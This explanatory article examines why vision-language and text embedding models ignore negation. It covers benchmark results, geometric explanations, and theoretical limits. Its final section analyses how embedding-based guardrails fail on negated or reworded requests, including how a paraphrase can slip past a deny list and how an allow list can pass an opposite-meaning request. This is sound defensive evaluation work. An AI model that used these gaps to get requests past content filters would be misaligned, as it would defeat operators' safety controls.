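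Different versions of CLIP scored between 57% and 59% on NegRefCOCOg, and versions of SigLIP between 62% and 63%, where guessing gives 50%. With only 440 items, each score has a margin of error of nearly five points, so the small differences between versions are weak evidence that one is better than another. Every phrase contains a negation, so there is no affirmative baseline, and some errors may come from difficulty recognising an action in part of a photograph rather than from the negation.

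### Why retrieval scores can mislead

SigLIP 2 did worse than CLIP on NegBench's multiple-choice questions but much better on its retrieval task, where Alshehri and colleagues report a recall@5 of 64.1% for SigLIP 2 and 48.0% for CLIP. This is probably because SigLIP 2 is better at retrieval in general, as it also scored higher with ordinary captions (73.5% against 55.3%). A model can find the pie-making photograph from the pies, pots and pans while ignoring the statement about the fork, so high recall is weak evidence that it handles negation.

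In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) identify two flaws in such scores. One is false negatives, which are correct results that the benchmark counts as wrong. Many COCO photographs match a query for a clean, empty kitchen with no person in it, but only one counts as the right answer, so recall can penalise a model for returning any of the others.

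The other flaw is that recall can miss a collapse after fine-tuning. Singh and colleagues made ConCLIP by fine-tuning CLIP on CC-Neg. Sammani and colleagues found that ConCLIP returned unrelated images when the query contained a negation. This fits an earlier finding by Alhamoud and colleagues that ConCLIP gives negated captions nearly the same vector whatever object they mention. ConCLIP nevertheless has higher recall on NegBench than the original CLIP.

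As an alternative, Sammani and colleagues use a multimodal language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in words, as a judge. For the query "a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier", they first ask the judge whether the retrieved image shows a supermarket with a shopping cart. If it answers "yes", they ask whether there is a cashier. The result counts as correct only if the second answer is "no". Both questions are affirmative, so the judge doesn't have to interpret a negation. The method also needs no labelled images, so researchers can use it on a collection of any size.

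They applied the judge to NegBench and to SimpleNeg, their own set of 900 short queries over 25,000 photographs. The table's first column of figures gives recall@5, and the other columns give the share of top-ranked images that the largest judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, accepted.

| Model | NegBench, recall@5 | NegBench, scene correct | NegBench, scene and negation correct | SimpleNeg, scene and negation correct |
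|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 47% | 47.2% | 40.3% | 44.9% |
| ConCLIP | 51% | 47.2% | 41.6% | 30.7% |
| NegCLIP | 64% | 62.0% | 53.1% | 46.0% |

The judge rated ConCLIP far below CLIP on SimpleNeg but still slightly above it on NegBench. Replacing the metric was therefore not enough to reveal the collapse, and SimpleNeg's shorter queries probably mattered too. Long NegBench captions contain many details besides the negation that can lead a model to a suitable image.

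The judge's combined score still mixes two abilities, finding the right scene and satisfying the negation. When CLIP's top image showed the right scene, it also satisfied the negation in about 85% of cases (40.3 divided by 47.2). For NegCLIP, the figure is 86%, so its lead of almost 13 points on NegBench comes almost entirely from finding the right scene more often. Even the 85% is weak evidence that CLIP understands negation, because many photographs of kitchens show no fork anyway. CLIP reaches this figure although it ranks images in nearly the same order for "a X" and "no X", as Alshehri and colleagues found.

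### Do multimodal language models fail in the same way?

In the most direct comparison, Alhamoud and colleagues gave NegBench's multiple-choice questions to LLaVA, a multimodal language model. LLaVA uses an image encoder from CLIP but passes the output to a language model, which receives all four captions together. LLaVA did much better than the CLIP models. CLIP's image encoder evidently supplies enough information to answer many questions that CLIP gets wrong when it chooses captions by similarity score.

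Multimodal language models still have trouble when negation changes the answer to a question. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) negated existing questions about images, so "Who wrote this book?" became "Who did not write this book?" The model chose between two answers, and the right answer to the original question was wrong for the negated one. Across 20 models and 7,379 questions, accuracy fell by an average of 29.7 percentage points. The best model, Qwen2-VL-72B, fell from 92.2% to 72.7%. Humans scored 89% on a sample of 100 questions, and most of their errors came from missing specialist knowledge.

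A model that matched Qwen2-VL-72B's accuracy on the original questions but ignored every "not" would score only 7.8% on the negated ones, because it would keep choosing the answer that was right before the negation. Qwen2-VL-72B scored 72.7%, which implies that it accounted for the negation in about 77% of questions, if negation did not otherwise affect its accuracy. Missing the negation in the rest is a serious weakness, but CLIP's 3% on negative captions suggests that dual encoders have a larger one.

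The same reasoning helps explain why performance doesn't rise steadily with size. Zhang and colleagues found that in some model families, medium-sized models did worse on negated questions than small ones, while the largest did better again. A medium-sized model that answers more ordinary questions correctly, but still answers negated ones as if "not" were absent, will choose the wrong option more consistently.

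The problem persists in newer models, at least the smaller ones. *Skeleton-and-Strategy Prompting* (Cai, Rostami and Thomason, October 2026) reported NegVQA scores of 73.2% for LLaVA-OneVision2-8B, 70.6% for Qwen3VL-8B and 65.1% for InternVL3-8B. Qwen3VL-2B scored 51.0%, about the same as guessing. Adding an outline of the question and a one-sentence strategy for answering it raised InternVL3-8B's score to 79.1%. The image was the same, so some of that model's errors came from how it interpreted the question.

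Cai and colleagues also tested 1,000 questions that express negation without "not", "no" or "without". GPT-4o scored 56.6% on these and Qwen3VL-8B 50.5%. A language model generated the questions, so some may be ambiguous. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the other models in the test are small, so today's strongest models may well do better.

Other models therefore also have difficulty with negation, but only dual encoders fail almost completely on negative captions. Multimodal language models also let a designer avoid negated questions, which are harder. A monitor can prompt the model with "Is the worker wearing a helmet?" and raise an alarm when the answer is "no", just as the judge checks for a cashier.

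### Long texts and rules

The failure of dual encoders to handle negation in short captions about objects is well established, because it recurs across several models, image collections and test designs. It is directly relevant to some safety uses, such as an example from Alhamoud and colleagues in which an inspector searches for "construction sites with no barriers". A model with affirmation bias would tend to return sites with barriers and miss the dangerous ones.

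NegBench, CC-Neg and NegRefCOCOg, like NevIR, don't test prohibitions, so their scores can't predict how often a system would wrongly report that someone has broken a rule. The original CLIP also accepts at most 77 tokens, so it can't take in a page of safety instructions.

*Benchmarking MLLMs via Cognitive Expected Scene Graph for Safety-Critical Visual Negation Understanding* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses captions that are closer to long safety texts. They average 32 words and run up to 122, and every sentence states that some safety measure is missing. One describes a man using an angle grinder without a guard, a face shield or a nearby fire extinguisher. The researchers had 13 multimodal language models write such captions and compared them with reference captions that GPT-4o helped produce and people reviewed.

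The models were mostly right about the missing objects they named, but they left out more than half of those in the references. For Claude Opus 4.8, 78.4% of the missing objects it named were correct, and it found 45.4% of those in the references. For GPT-5.4, the same figures were 75.3% and 34.7%. Multiple-choice tests can't reveal such omissions because the answer options already name the objects to check. A model that correctly answers "Is there a fire extinguisher?" may still fail to mention that one is missing unless asked.

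Jiang and colleagues also tested CLIPScore, which rates a caption by its CLIP similarity to the image. CLIPScore agreed with GPT-4o about which of two descriptions of the same scene was better in only 56.7% of pairs, where chance is 50%. This suggests that CLIP similarity is a poor measure of the quality of longer safety descriptions. But the descriptions differed in completeness and wording as well as negation, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of negation.

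## Why the similarity score ignores "not"

Negation blindness appears both in text models and in models that match images with text. A short calculation shows how small polarity's share of a vector must be when a sentence and its negation score almost the same. Let both vectors have length 1 and share a content part of size a. Let each also have a polarity part of size b, at right angles to the content and with opposite signs in the two sentences. Then a² + b² = 1, and

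cos(u, v) = a² − b² = 1 − 2b²

One model Cao tested gave the polar-bear sentence and its negation a similarity of 0.94. Solving 0.94 = 1 − 2b² gives b² = 0.03, so polarity makes up 3% of the embedding's squared length and content makes up the other 97%.

This is an idealisation, because real models need not store polarity on one axis or give the two sentences equal and opposite values. If only the negated sentence had a polarity part, the same 0.94 would mean that polarity makes up about 12% of that sentence's squared length, so the share is small in both cases.

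Other changes to a sentence can easily outweigh such a small part, as rewording did in the polar-bear example. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) makes a similar comparison for models that match text with audio. It divides the drop in similarity from reversing a query's polarity by the drop from replacing one of the sounds named in the query. The ratio averaged 0.30 over five versions of LAION-CLAP and was 0.12 for WAVE-7B. For both models, the negated query was also slightly closer to its affirmative version than to its own paraphrase.

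### Separating the concepts from the rest of the query

Even a small polarity part could be useful if it pointed in the right direction. Alshehri and colleagues investigated this in one version of CLIP (ViT-B/32), using COCO photographs labeled with the objects they show.

For the query "a X", CLIP scored a photograph with the object above one without it in 88% of pairs, so it detects objects well. For "no X", it ranked the photographs in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 means an identical order. Photographs without the object therefore scored higher in only about 12% of pairs, as we would expect if "no" had no effect.

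Changing "and" to "or" also left a correlation of about 0.94, roughly the same as harmless rewording (0.95). Replacing an object, as in "bird and dog" for "cat and dog", lowered it to 0.47 according to the paper's text, or 0.64 according to one of its captions. By either figure, the objects affect the correlation far more than the words that connect them.

Alshehri and colleagues then took pairs of objects, A and B, and sorted the photographs into those showing both, only A, only B, or neither. For 91% of the pairs, the query "no A" had its highest average score on photographs that contain A. For the query "neither A nor B", the photographs with neither object never had the highest average score.

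To find the cause, they split the query's vector t into two parts. Let t_A and t_B be the vectors of "a A" and "a B". The first part is the combination of these two that comes closest to t, and the second is the residual t_⊥, everything left over:

t = α t_A + ω t_B + t_⊥

The score of an image with vector v splits in the same way:

v · t = α (v · t_A) + ω (v · t_B) + v · t_⊥

The first two terms are a weighted sum of how well the image matches each object. If both weights are positive, an object in the picture can only raise this sum, so any penalty for it has to come from the residual. In CLIP, the weights for A and B were almost equal for "and", "or" and "neither". For "a A but not a B", the split was 59% for A and 41% for B, so an image that contains B still gets a higher sum, even though the query excludes B.

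Alshehri and colleagues use two measures to describe the residual. The first, operator gain, is the residual's share of the variance in scores across images:

G = Var(v · t_⊥) / [Var(v · t_span) + Var(v · t_⊥)]

Here t_span stands for α t_A + ω t_B. When G is near 0, the objects alone practically determine the ranking. The researchers also derive how often adding the residual would reverse the order of two images:

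P = 1/2 − (1/π) arcsin √(1 − G)

With G at 0.1, about 10% of pairs would change places. With G at 0.5, where the residual has as much variance as the concept part, 25% would, whereas "no X" should reverse most pairs in which only one image shows X. The formula assumes that the two parts vary independently, which is only roughly true, since their correlation averaged about 0.31 in absolute value.

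Operator alignment measures whether the residual points the right way. It is the AUC when the residual alone ranks the images. For a single negated object, alignment was 68%. The researchers then amplified the residual by a factor λ:

t_λ = α t_A + ω t_B + λ t_⊥

At λ = 1 this is the original query, and as λ grows the ranking approaches the one the residual alone would give. Accuracy on negated queries rose from 12% to about 66%. This increase is the main evidence for a failure of execution, in which the polarity signal is present but the concept part outweighs it.

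The signal is weak, however. At 66%, about a third of the pairs are still in the wrong order. The wording also matters: in an appendix, alignment was 65% for "not a X", 59% for "without a X", 55% for "lacking a X" and 53% for "no X". With "no", CLIP's vector seems to contain hardly any usable signal, so a failure of representation contributes too.

The residuals for different objects point in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.65. Yet when Alshehri and colleagues used one object's residual to rank images for another, alignment fell to 51%. The shared direction therefore seems to mark that something is negated without identifying what. To reject dogs, a query needs the part of the residual that is specific to dogs.

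Amplifying the residual leaves the ranking for "neither A nor B" inverted, because the residual's alignment is 17%, far below chance. The residual gave an average of 0.063 to images with both objects and 0.004 to images with neither, so it tracks how prominent the named objects are. "Not A and not B" gave almost the same result, so the grammar makes little difference. Subtracting the residual would in principle raise the alignment to 83%, but a system would first have to recognise a "neither" query, and the logic would then come from that step and not from the vector.

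### Other signs that CLIP encodes polarity

*How and where does CLIP process negation?* (Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt, 2024) traced the word "no" through CLIP's text encoder. It used 505 images from the VALSE benchmark, each paired with two sentences such as "There are giraffes" and "There are no giraffes". CLIP chose the right sentence in 68.6% of cases.

The researchers used causal tracing. They ran the negated sentence through the encoder and recorded its internal state at every layer and word position. They then ran the sentence without "no" and inserted one of the recorded states. If this moved the image's score towards that of the negated sentence, the inserted state carried information about the negation. Up to layer 3, almost all of the effect came from the position of "no". At layer 4 it shifted to the last two positions, and from layer 8 it was concentrated in the last one, which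 CLIP uses to produce the text's final vector, so the negation reaches the output.

These traces come only from the 153 cases that CLIP got right by a clear margin, so they show how it processes negation when it succeeds. In a second analysis that included the errors, a few attention heads, the components that pass information between word positions, responded selectively to "no", equally in correct and incorrect cases. CLIP's mistakes on this task therefore don't come from failing to detect the word.

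Sammani and colleagues took 4,000 COCO captions and had a language model write a negated version of each, with varied wording. They then trained a linear classifier to distinguish the original captions from the negated ones using the encoder's internal state at the last position. In three versions of CLIP, the classifier was at least 99% accurate at layer 4, where Quantmeyer and colleagues saw information about the negation move to the end of the sentence. The classifier's weights define a "negation direction", which Sammani's group later used to steer the encoder.

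The 99% accuracy shows that CLIP encodes the presence of a negation, but not that it encodes what is negated. "A cat but no dog" and "a dog but no cat" both contain a negation, so a classifier could label both correctly without telling them apart. Accuracy was also higher in the middle layers than in the late ones, and a search engine receives only the final output.

That output still shows some separation between affirmative and negated sentences. In *Not Just What's There*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) plotted CLIP's text vectors in two dimensions and found that the two versions of a sentence lie close together but look separable. Such plots distort distances, so the measurements by Alshehri and colleagues are stronger evidence. They found that adding "not" moves the text vector by 31% of its length. In the idealised calculation, that shift corresponds to a polarity share of 2.4%, close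 to the 3% from Cao's text example.

How can CLIP choose the right sentence in 68.6% of the VALSE cases and order only 12% of image pairs correctly for "no X"? The difference between the tasks probably explains much of this. When a system compares two captions for one image, the difference between their scores is

v · t("no X") − v · t("X") = v · [t("no X") − t("X")]

When a system compares one image with two captions that differ only by a negation, the content the captions share cancels out, and only the change caused by the negation remains. This doesn't happen when a system ranks many images for one caption. A monitor that compares a frame with both "a worker wearing a helmet" and "a worker not wearing a helmet" therefore has an advantage over one that applies a threshold to a single score. The advantage is limited, since CLIP reached only 60.8% accuracy on paired captions about faces.

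For text embeddings, the evidence is less direct. Cao suggests that they contain information about negation but give it too little weight. Cao improved their handling of negation by re-weighting the numbers in the vectors without retraining the models, which could not have worked if the vectors contained no information about it.

*Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind* (Naser Moghadasi, 2026) found a similar pattern for sentiment in eleven text encoders released between 2021 and 2026. A linear classifier could tell positive from negative film reviews with up to 91.3% accuracy, but two reviews with the same sentiment were on average only 0.003 to 0.064 more similar than two with opposite sentiments. In four of the models, the direction that separates positive from negative reviews accounted for 2.4% to 6.7% of the total variance. Sentiment differs from negation, since "dreadful" is negative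 without any "not", but the result shows that a text model can encode an attribute clearly even when the attribute has little effect on similarity.

### Are there too few negated captions?

One explanation for CLIP's failure is that its training data rarely contains negation. Park and colleagues counted negation words in LAION-400M, a public collection often used to train models like CLIP, and found them in 2.91 million of 414 million captions, or 0.7%. Xiao and colleagues' figure of "at most 0.7%" comes from Park and colleagues, so it isn't a second count. The figure also doesn't describe the original CLIP's training data, which OpenAI collected separately.

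The low share makes sense because people usually write captions about what a picture shows. Many of the negations that do occur have nothing to do with the picture. One caption is about a rib recipe that the reader will not fail with, and another is about how to change a car battery without losing settings. A model can't learn from such captions what the absence of an object looks like.

A model learns little even from relevant negations if they never share a training batch with their opposites. The original CLIP used batches of 32,768 pairs, so if 0.7% of captions contain a negation, each batch would have about 230 of them. But as Sammani and colleagues point out, a batch will rarely contain both "a dog on the grass" and "a dog not on the grass". A model that only checks for dogs and grass can therefore achieve a low loss.

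The scarcity of negated captions in training data is only part of the cause. Park and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on 229,000 image-text pairs with such captions and raised its accuracy on VALSE from 71.0% to 80.2%. However, all the fine-tuned models that Alshehri and colleagues tested, including this one, still scored images containing X above images without it for the text "no X". Scarcity also can't easily explain negation blindness in text embeddings, because ordinary prose often states what is not the case.

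### Does the training reward topic?

For text models, another explanation is that training rewards shared topics and contexts. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) attributes the closeness of negated pairs to the distributional hypothesis, the idea that words in similar contexts have similar meanings. "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" fit into many of the same contexts, so context gives a model little information for separating them. Naser Moghadasi makes a similar argument about contrastive training, where the matching pairs are usually related by topic, such as a title and its article. Judged by topic, "this film is superb" and "this film is dreadful" match almost perfectly.

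Naser Moghadasi tested whether the models were running in the wrong mode. One model, Jina-v5-small, can embed a text for search or for classification using the same weights. In classification mode, it was better at finding reviews with the same sentiment, and mean average precision, a measure of ranking quality, rose from 63.2% to 73.8%. The average gap in similarity between same-sentiment and opposite-sentiment pairs rose only from 0.039 to 0.043. The mode therefore explains some of the weakness, and training may explain the rest, but this test covered only one model.

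Another result in the same study fits the explanation less well. Naser Moghadasi found a gap of only 0.02 to 0.08 for the topics of news articles, but it should be much larger if training favoured topic over sentiment. The gap depends on how widely a model spreads its vectors, and broad news categories may be a poor stand-in for the topic of a sentence. Still, a small gap alone doesn't prove that training neglected an attribute.

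The data explanation and the topic explanation overlap, because the data determines which differences contrastive training rewards. Zhang and colleagues' search models did better on exclusion queries after training on more varied questions, which suggests that this type of training doesn't prevent models from learning negation.

### Can a single vector express "without"?

Kim, Choi and colleagues (*Know-Thy-Not*, 2026) argue that more or better data would not be enough to fix negation blindness. They distinguish dilution, where a dog in the image doesn't affect the similarity score for "a cat without a dog", from rejection, where the dog lowers the score. In their view, a single-vector query can at best achieve dilution.

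Their model gives every concept its own axis. An image has an activation α on each axis and a text has a coefficient β, and the score is the sum of the products αβ. Take two images of the same cat, one of which also shows a dog. The difference between their scores is

s(cat) − s(cat and dog) = −α_dog β_dog

Since α_dog is positive when the image shows a dog, the image without the dog scores higher only if β_dog is negative. But the images that match the caption contain no dogs, so their average is zero on the dog axis, and pulling the text vector towards this average doesn't make β_dog negative. With the vector's length fixed at 1, the best value of β_dog is exactly zero, which gives the two images the same score.

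The argument rests on several premises of unequal importance. The first is that concepts have separate axes at right angles. This is unrealistic for related concepts such as cats and dogs, but relaxing it doesn't help CLIP, because if the two axes overlap, pulling the text towards cats also pulls it towards dogs.

A second premise is that an image's activation for an absent object is zero. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that in real models it stays above zero. Dropping this premise doesn't solve CLIP's problem with negation either, because the average of the matching images then has a positive value on the dog axis and pulls β_dog above zero.

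The weak premise is that training only pulls matching pairs together, when it also pushes the others apart. For a caption whose matching image has the vector v₊, the part of the loss that compares the caption with all images in the batch moves the text vector in the direction

v₊ − Σ_j p_j v_j

Here p_j is the share of the total match that the model currently assigns to image j. On the dog axis, v₊ contributes zero, and the sum is positive if any image in the batch shows a dog. The training step therefore makes β_dog negative. This effect is strongest when the batch contains images of a cat with a dog, because the model assigns them a large p_j. The theorem holds for the part of the loss it covers, but not for the whole loss.

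Kim and colleagues address this in an appendix by approximating a text's vector as the sum of separate vectors for its words. "Dog" then contributes the same amount after "with" as after "without". Training can only give "without" a general offset, which lowers the score for dogs no more than for any other object that the query doesn't mention. ConCLIP behaves much like this, giving negated captions almost the same vector whatever they negate. But words do affect each other in real text encoders, as the causal tracing shows, so the approximation describes a shortcut that training may favour and doesn't prove that an encoder must take it.

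A single vector can express a simple exclusion. If cats lie on the first axis and dogs on the second, "a cat without a dog" can be the vector (0.71, −0.71). An image with only a cat, at (1, 0), then scores 0.71, and an image with both, at (0.71, 0.71), scores 0. *SpaceVLM* (2025) also builds a single vector for such queries and compares it with images using the ordinary dot product. It embeds the wanted and unwanted concepts separately, then picks a direction near the first and outside the neighbourhood of the second.

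Denying one concept at a time requires at most one more dimension. Suppose a model with d dimensions already answers every plain query correctly, so that the score for "X" exceeds a threshold τ exactly when the image shows X. If we append −τ to each text vector and 1 to each image vector, the score is positive exactly when the image shows X. The negative of the vector for "X" can then represent "not X", and rescaling the vectors to length 1 doesn't change the sign of any score. In practice, the difficulty is training an encoder that produces such vectors from ordinary sentences.

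Kim and colleagues also point out that a vector of length 1 can't have strongly negative coefficients for every absent concept at once. With 10,000 concepts and a coefficient of 0.7 for the one wanted concept, the other coefficients can be no lower than about −0.007 if all are equal. This limit hardly affects "a cat without a dog", which excludes one concept, but it matters for rules of the form "only A is allowed", which forbid everything else.

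### The claim that no ideal CLIP exists

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, make a broader claim. They argue that no space like CLIP's can represent basic image content correctly and also handle negation. Their definition of handling negation has three conditions:

- A text and its negation are less similar than any other pair of texts.
- An image of x matches "not x" less well than it matches any other text.
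- "Not x" and "not y" are more similar to each other than "x" and "y" are, because both describe most of the world.

According to Kang and colleagues, the first two conditions force the vector of "not x" to be the opposite of the vector of "x". Reversing both vectors leaves the angle between them unchanged, so "not x" and "not y" would be exactly as similar as "x" and "y", which breaks the third condition.

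However, the conditions as listed don't require exact opposites. Put the concepts at right angles to one another, add one further direction n for negation, and let

t(not x) = −0.71 x + 0.71 n

The similarity of "x" and "not x" is then −0.71, lower than that of any other pair. An image of x also has a similarity of −0.71 with "not x" and at least 0 with the other texts. Two negated texts have a similarity of 0.5, while two plain ones have 0. All three conditions hold, and the plain concepts are as distinct as before. The conclusion that a text and its negation must be exact opposites follows only if they are required to be as dissimilar as possible, not just less similar than other pairs.

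Kang and colleagues note that their conditions are lenient. Strictly, "not a dog" is true of every image without a dog, so it should have a similarity near 1 with all of them. No single vector can achieve this, because pictures of cars, kitchens and beaches would all have to lie close together. A vector can still put images with and without dogs on opposite sides of a similarity threshold.

Test results also don't suggest that using a single vector for each image or caption is currently the main obstacle. Kang and colleagues' own method keeps a vector for every word and image patch and scores them with a small network. In Alshehri and colleagues' comparison, it correctly answered 44.8% of NegBench's multiple-choice questions on COCO. NegBench's own single-vector CLIP model, fine-tuned on negated captions, reached 54.5%.

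Stronger limits apply to complicated sets of queries. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) links the number of dimensions a model needs to which documents are relevant to which queries. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) constructed queries and documents for which single vectors would have to be exponentially large, while models with several vectors per text need only polynomial size. Both results are about text retrieval, and neither is specific to negation. They are more relevant to a long policy that combines many conditions than to a single "not".

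### What may not carry over to text embeddings

The cosine calculation applies to any embedding, but most of the detailed evidence comes from CLIP. Alshehri et al., Quantmeyer et al. and Sammani et al. all studied text encoders trained on images and captions, and the first two focused mainly on the presence or absence of objects. These results don't show whether the residual of "neither A nor B" points the wrong way in a text-only model, or how much amplification would help there.

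Kim and colleagues' argument depends even more on images. A photograph cannot directly depict a missing dog, whereas a writer can state that there was no dog. A text model can be trained to match the question "Which countries did not replace nickel?" with a passage that names those countries. Both texts contain the negation, so pulling their vectors together could strengthen a polarity signal. This may be one reason some text models do better than chance when Frias holds word overlap constant.

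Text models can also fail because of the vectors they produce. Naser Moghadasi trained classifiers to detect offensive language and hate speech from the vectors of Harrier-OSS-v1-0.6B, a text encoder that Microsoft released in 2026. For offensive language, the classifier was only 0.3 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common answer, and for hate speech it was 1.6 points less accurate. A guardrail that puts a linear classifier on top of such an encoder could therefore fail even with a perfectly chosen threshold.

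## Guardrails that compare text with stored examples or rules

Embedding-based guardrails come in three designs. The first compares a request's embedding with those of forbidden examples, the second passes it to a small trained classifier, and the third uses it to look up the relevant clause of a written policy, which a language model then applies. Negation can cause errors at a different step in each.

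### Matching requests against denied examples

AISIX is a gateway that passes requests from a company's applications to language models. Its official documentation, API7's *Semantic Screening Guardrails*, describes a guardrail that, like WSO2's, blocks text close to a forbidden example. The gateway embeds each of the user's messages separately, up to eight by default, and compares each with every example on the operator's deny list. It refuses the whole request if any score reaches the threshold. If the operator adds an allow list, every message must also be close to an approved example, and a match with the deny list still blocks the request.

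Each denied example therefore blocks a cone of directions around its own vector. At a threshold of 0.47, which the documentation uses for illustration, the cone includes every text within about 62 degrees of the example. In Cao's tests of other models, the negated sentences scored at least 0.6 against their originals. If this model behaves similarly, a denied example also blocks its own negation.

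API7 provides no default threshold because scores differ too much between embedding models. In *Calibrate Semantic Screening Guardrails*, it reports testing five models on 1 September 2026 with 250 requests in English and Chinese, under policies on subjects such as weapons, illegal drugs and personal data. Each policy had four denied examples per language. The table shows the English results. The threshold is the lowest that blocks at most 5% of the 40 harmless requests, and the last column averages API7's five groups of prohibited requests.

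| Model | Highest score, harmless and unrelated | Highest score, harmless on a related topic | Median score, prohibited | Threshold | Prohibited requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-small | 0.228 | 0.498 | 0.448 | 0.47 | 47% |
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.198 | 0.462 | 0.487 | 0.43 | 63% |
| qwen3-embedding-8b | 0.459 | 0.657 | 0.664 | 0.63 | 59% |
| bge-m3 | 0.480 | 0.629 | 0.600 | 0.61 | 49% |
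| gemini-embedding-001 | 0.542 | 0.676 | 0.731 | 0.67 | 89% |

A fixed default threshold is risky with differences this large. WSO2's *Semantic Prompt Guard*, for example, has a default of 0.65. On API7's requests, that threshold would miss more than half of the prohibited requests with text-embedding-3-small and block at least one harmless request with gemini-embedding-001.

Unrelated requests are easy to separate from prohibited ones, but harmless requests on the same topic are not. On four of the models, between 44% and 57% of the prohibited requests scored no higher than the top-scoring harmless request on a related topic, compared with 12% on gemini-embedding-001. This comparison is strict because it depends on a single harmless request, which may be unusual, but on two of the models even the median prohibited request scored below that harmless request.

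A question about how to prevent a harm would belong among the harmless requests on a related topic. But API7 doesn't describe a group of negated or preventive requests, so its results don't show how much of the overlap comes from negation. Its guide checks a new guardrail with two requests that are easy to tell apart, a question about the weather and a rewording of a denied example. API7's *AISIX 1.0.0* (2026) suggests a harder case, a customer who quotes a forbidden instruction in order to report a suspected attack, but gives no score for it.

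Some filters only need to recognise a topic. Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi, in *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation*, built one for a Japanese chatbot that answers questions about export controls. They averaged the embeddings of 86 questions on the subject:

C = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e₈₆) / 86

The filter refuses a question q if cos(q, C) is below a threshold. It is meant to stop people from using an expensive language model for unrelated questions. "Which lasers need an export licence?" and "Which lasers do not need an export licence?" should both pass, so negation blindness does no harm here, though it would make the filter unsuitable for deciding whether an export is legal.

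### Training a classifier on the embedding

Reflex-Guard, the filter by Ahmed and colleagues, embeds each prompt with bge-small-en-v1.5, a model with 33 million parameters, and passes the 384 numbers to one of seven types of classifier. The simplest is logistic regression, the weighted sum described earlier:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₈₄x₃₈₄ + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the embedding, and training fits the weights w and the constant b to prompts labelled harmful or harmless. The filter blocks a prompt if the estimated probability of harm, p, is at least 0.25.

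Ahmed and colleagues used 30,568 prompts, 26,000 of them for training. HistGradientBoosting, which combines many small decision trees, caught 95.9% of harmful prompts and took about 45 milliseconds per prompt. LightGBM, a similar method, caught 95.8% and took 37.6 milliseconds. Their summary combines the 95.9% from the first classifier with the 37.6 milliseconds from the second. Logistic regression caught 94.7% of harmful prompts and blocked 5.4% of harmless ones.

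The false alarm rates are less certain. HistGradientBoosting's precision of 95.2% implies that it blocked roughly 120 of the 2,000 harmless test prompts. But Ahmed and colleagues also report that none of those prompts received a harm probability above 0.027, which would mean it blocked none.

They report no results on negated prompts, and their data make it hard to infer any. All the harmless prompts come from AlpacaEval, a general collection of instructions, while the harmful ones come from four collections of hostile prompts. A classifier can therefore do well partly by recognising each collection's typical subjects and style. Some harmless prompts are legitimate questions about sensitive subjects such as medicine and historical violence, which makes the test harder. But a high score still doesn't show that the classifier can tell a request for a harmful act from a question about avoiding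 it.

### Looking up the relevant policy clause

A written policy often contains conditions that are hard to express as a list of examples. To apply such a policy, the operator can split it into clauses and embed each one. The system then retrieves the clauses whose embeddings are most similar to that of an incoming request, and prompts a language model with those clauses and the request to decide whether the policy allows the request.

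The embedding model now only selects what the language model reads, which it can do without handling negation precisely. The danger is that the search can leave out text the language model needs. If a prohibition and its exception are in separate clauses, the language model may receive only one of them.

Receiving the right clause doesn't guarantee the right decision either, because added text can change a language model's judgement. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which five language models judged 6,795 harmful requests, once alone and once with five retrieved Wikipedia passages. The verdict changed in 10.9% of cases on average, and 72% of these changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. When the models judged a chatbot's answers instead of the requests, the verdict changed in 8.4% of cases. Adding a single passage caused most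 of the effect.

These figures don't measure how well a guardrail applies a policy, because the passages were irrelevant to whether a request was harmful, while a policy clause is meant to affect that judgment. The models tested were three versions of Llama Guard and two of gpt-oss, so newer models may be more stable.

### One rule in all three designs

Suppose a landlord's chatbot for tenants has the rule "Do not explain how to disable a smoke alarm, unless the tenant is replacing it." The operator's deny list contains "How do I disable a smoke alarm?" The table shows what each design would probably do with three requests, based on how the designs work rather than on measurements.

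| Request | Correct decision | Deny list | Trained classifier | Clause lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How do I disable the smoke alarm in my kitchen?" | Block | Blocks | Blocks if the training data cover such requests | Blocks if the search finds the rule |
| "How do I paint my kitchen without disabling the smoke alarm?" | Answer | May block, since the topic and most of the key words match | May block if it learned the topic rather than the intent | Answers if the language model interprets "without" correctly |
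| "How do I disable the smoke alarm in my kitchen while I fit a new one?" | Answer | Blocks | Blocks unless the training labels include the exception | Answers if the search also finds the exception |

The operator of the deny list can raise the threshold until the tenant who wants to paint gets an answer. But Cao and Frias found that a negated sentence often scores higher than a paraphrase, so the higher threshold may also let through a tenant who asks the forbidden question in other words.

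The exception is even harder to handle, because the request contains almost the whole denied example and adds a condition. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) describes the same problem in systems that reuse stored answers, where an added constraint changes the correct answer but hardly changes the query's embedding. In AISIX, the operator can't solve this by adding the exception to the allow list, because the deny list takes precedence. If the allow list took precedence instead, an allowed example about disabling an alarm during a replacement could also let through the plain request to disable one, because the two are close in the embedding space.

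An allow list can also let through a request that means the opposite of an approved one. If the list contains "How do I keep the smoke alarm working?", then "How do I keep the smoke alarm from working?" will probably pass too, even though the word "from" makes it a request that the rule forbids.

A general-purpose classifier like Reflex-Guard is not given the landlord's rule. It learned what counts as harmful from its training labels, so it may allow the forbidden request if its training data contained nothing similar. To add the exception, the operator would have to retrain the classifier with labelled examples of tenants replacing their alarms.

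Clause lookup can express the exception directly if the exception is stored with the rule, but many policies separate them. The prohibition might refer to "life-safety equipment", while another clause encourages staff to help with "smoke alarm maintenance". A search for the clause closest to the forbidden request could return only the second clause, which would support answering and give the language model no grounds to refuse. If the search returns only the prohibition, the language model will refuse the tenant who is fitting a new alarm.

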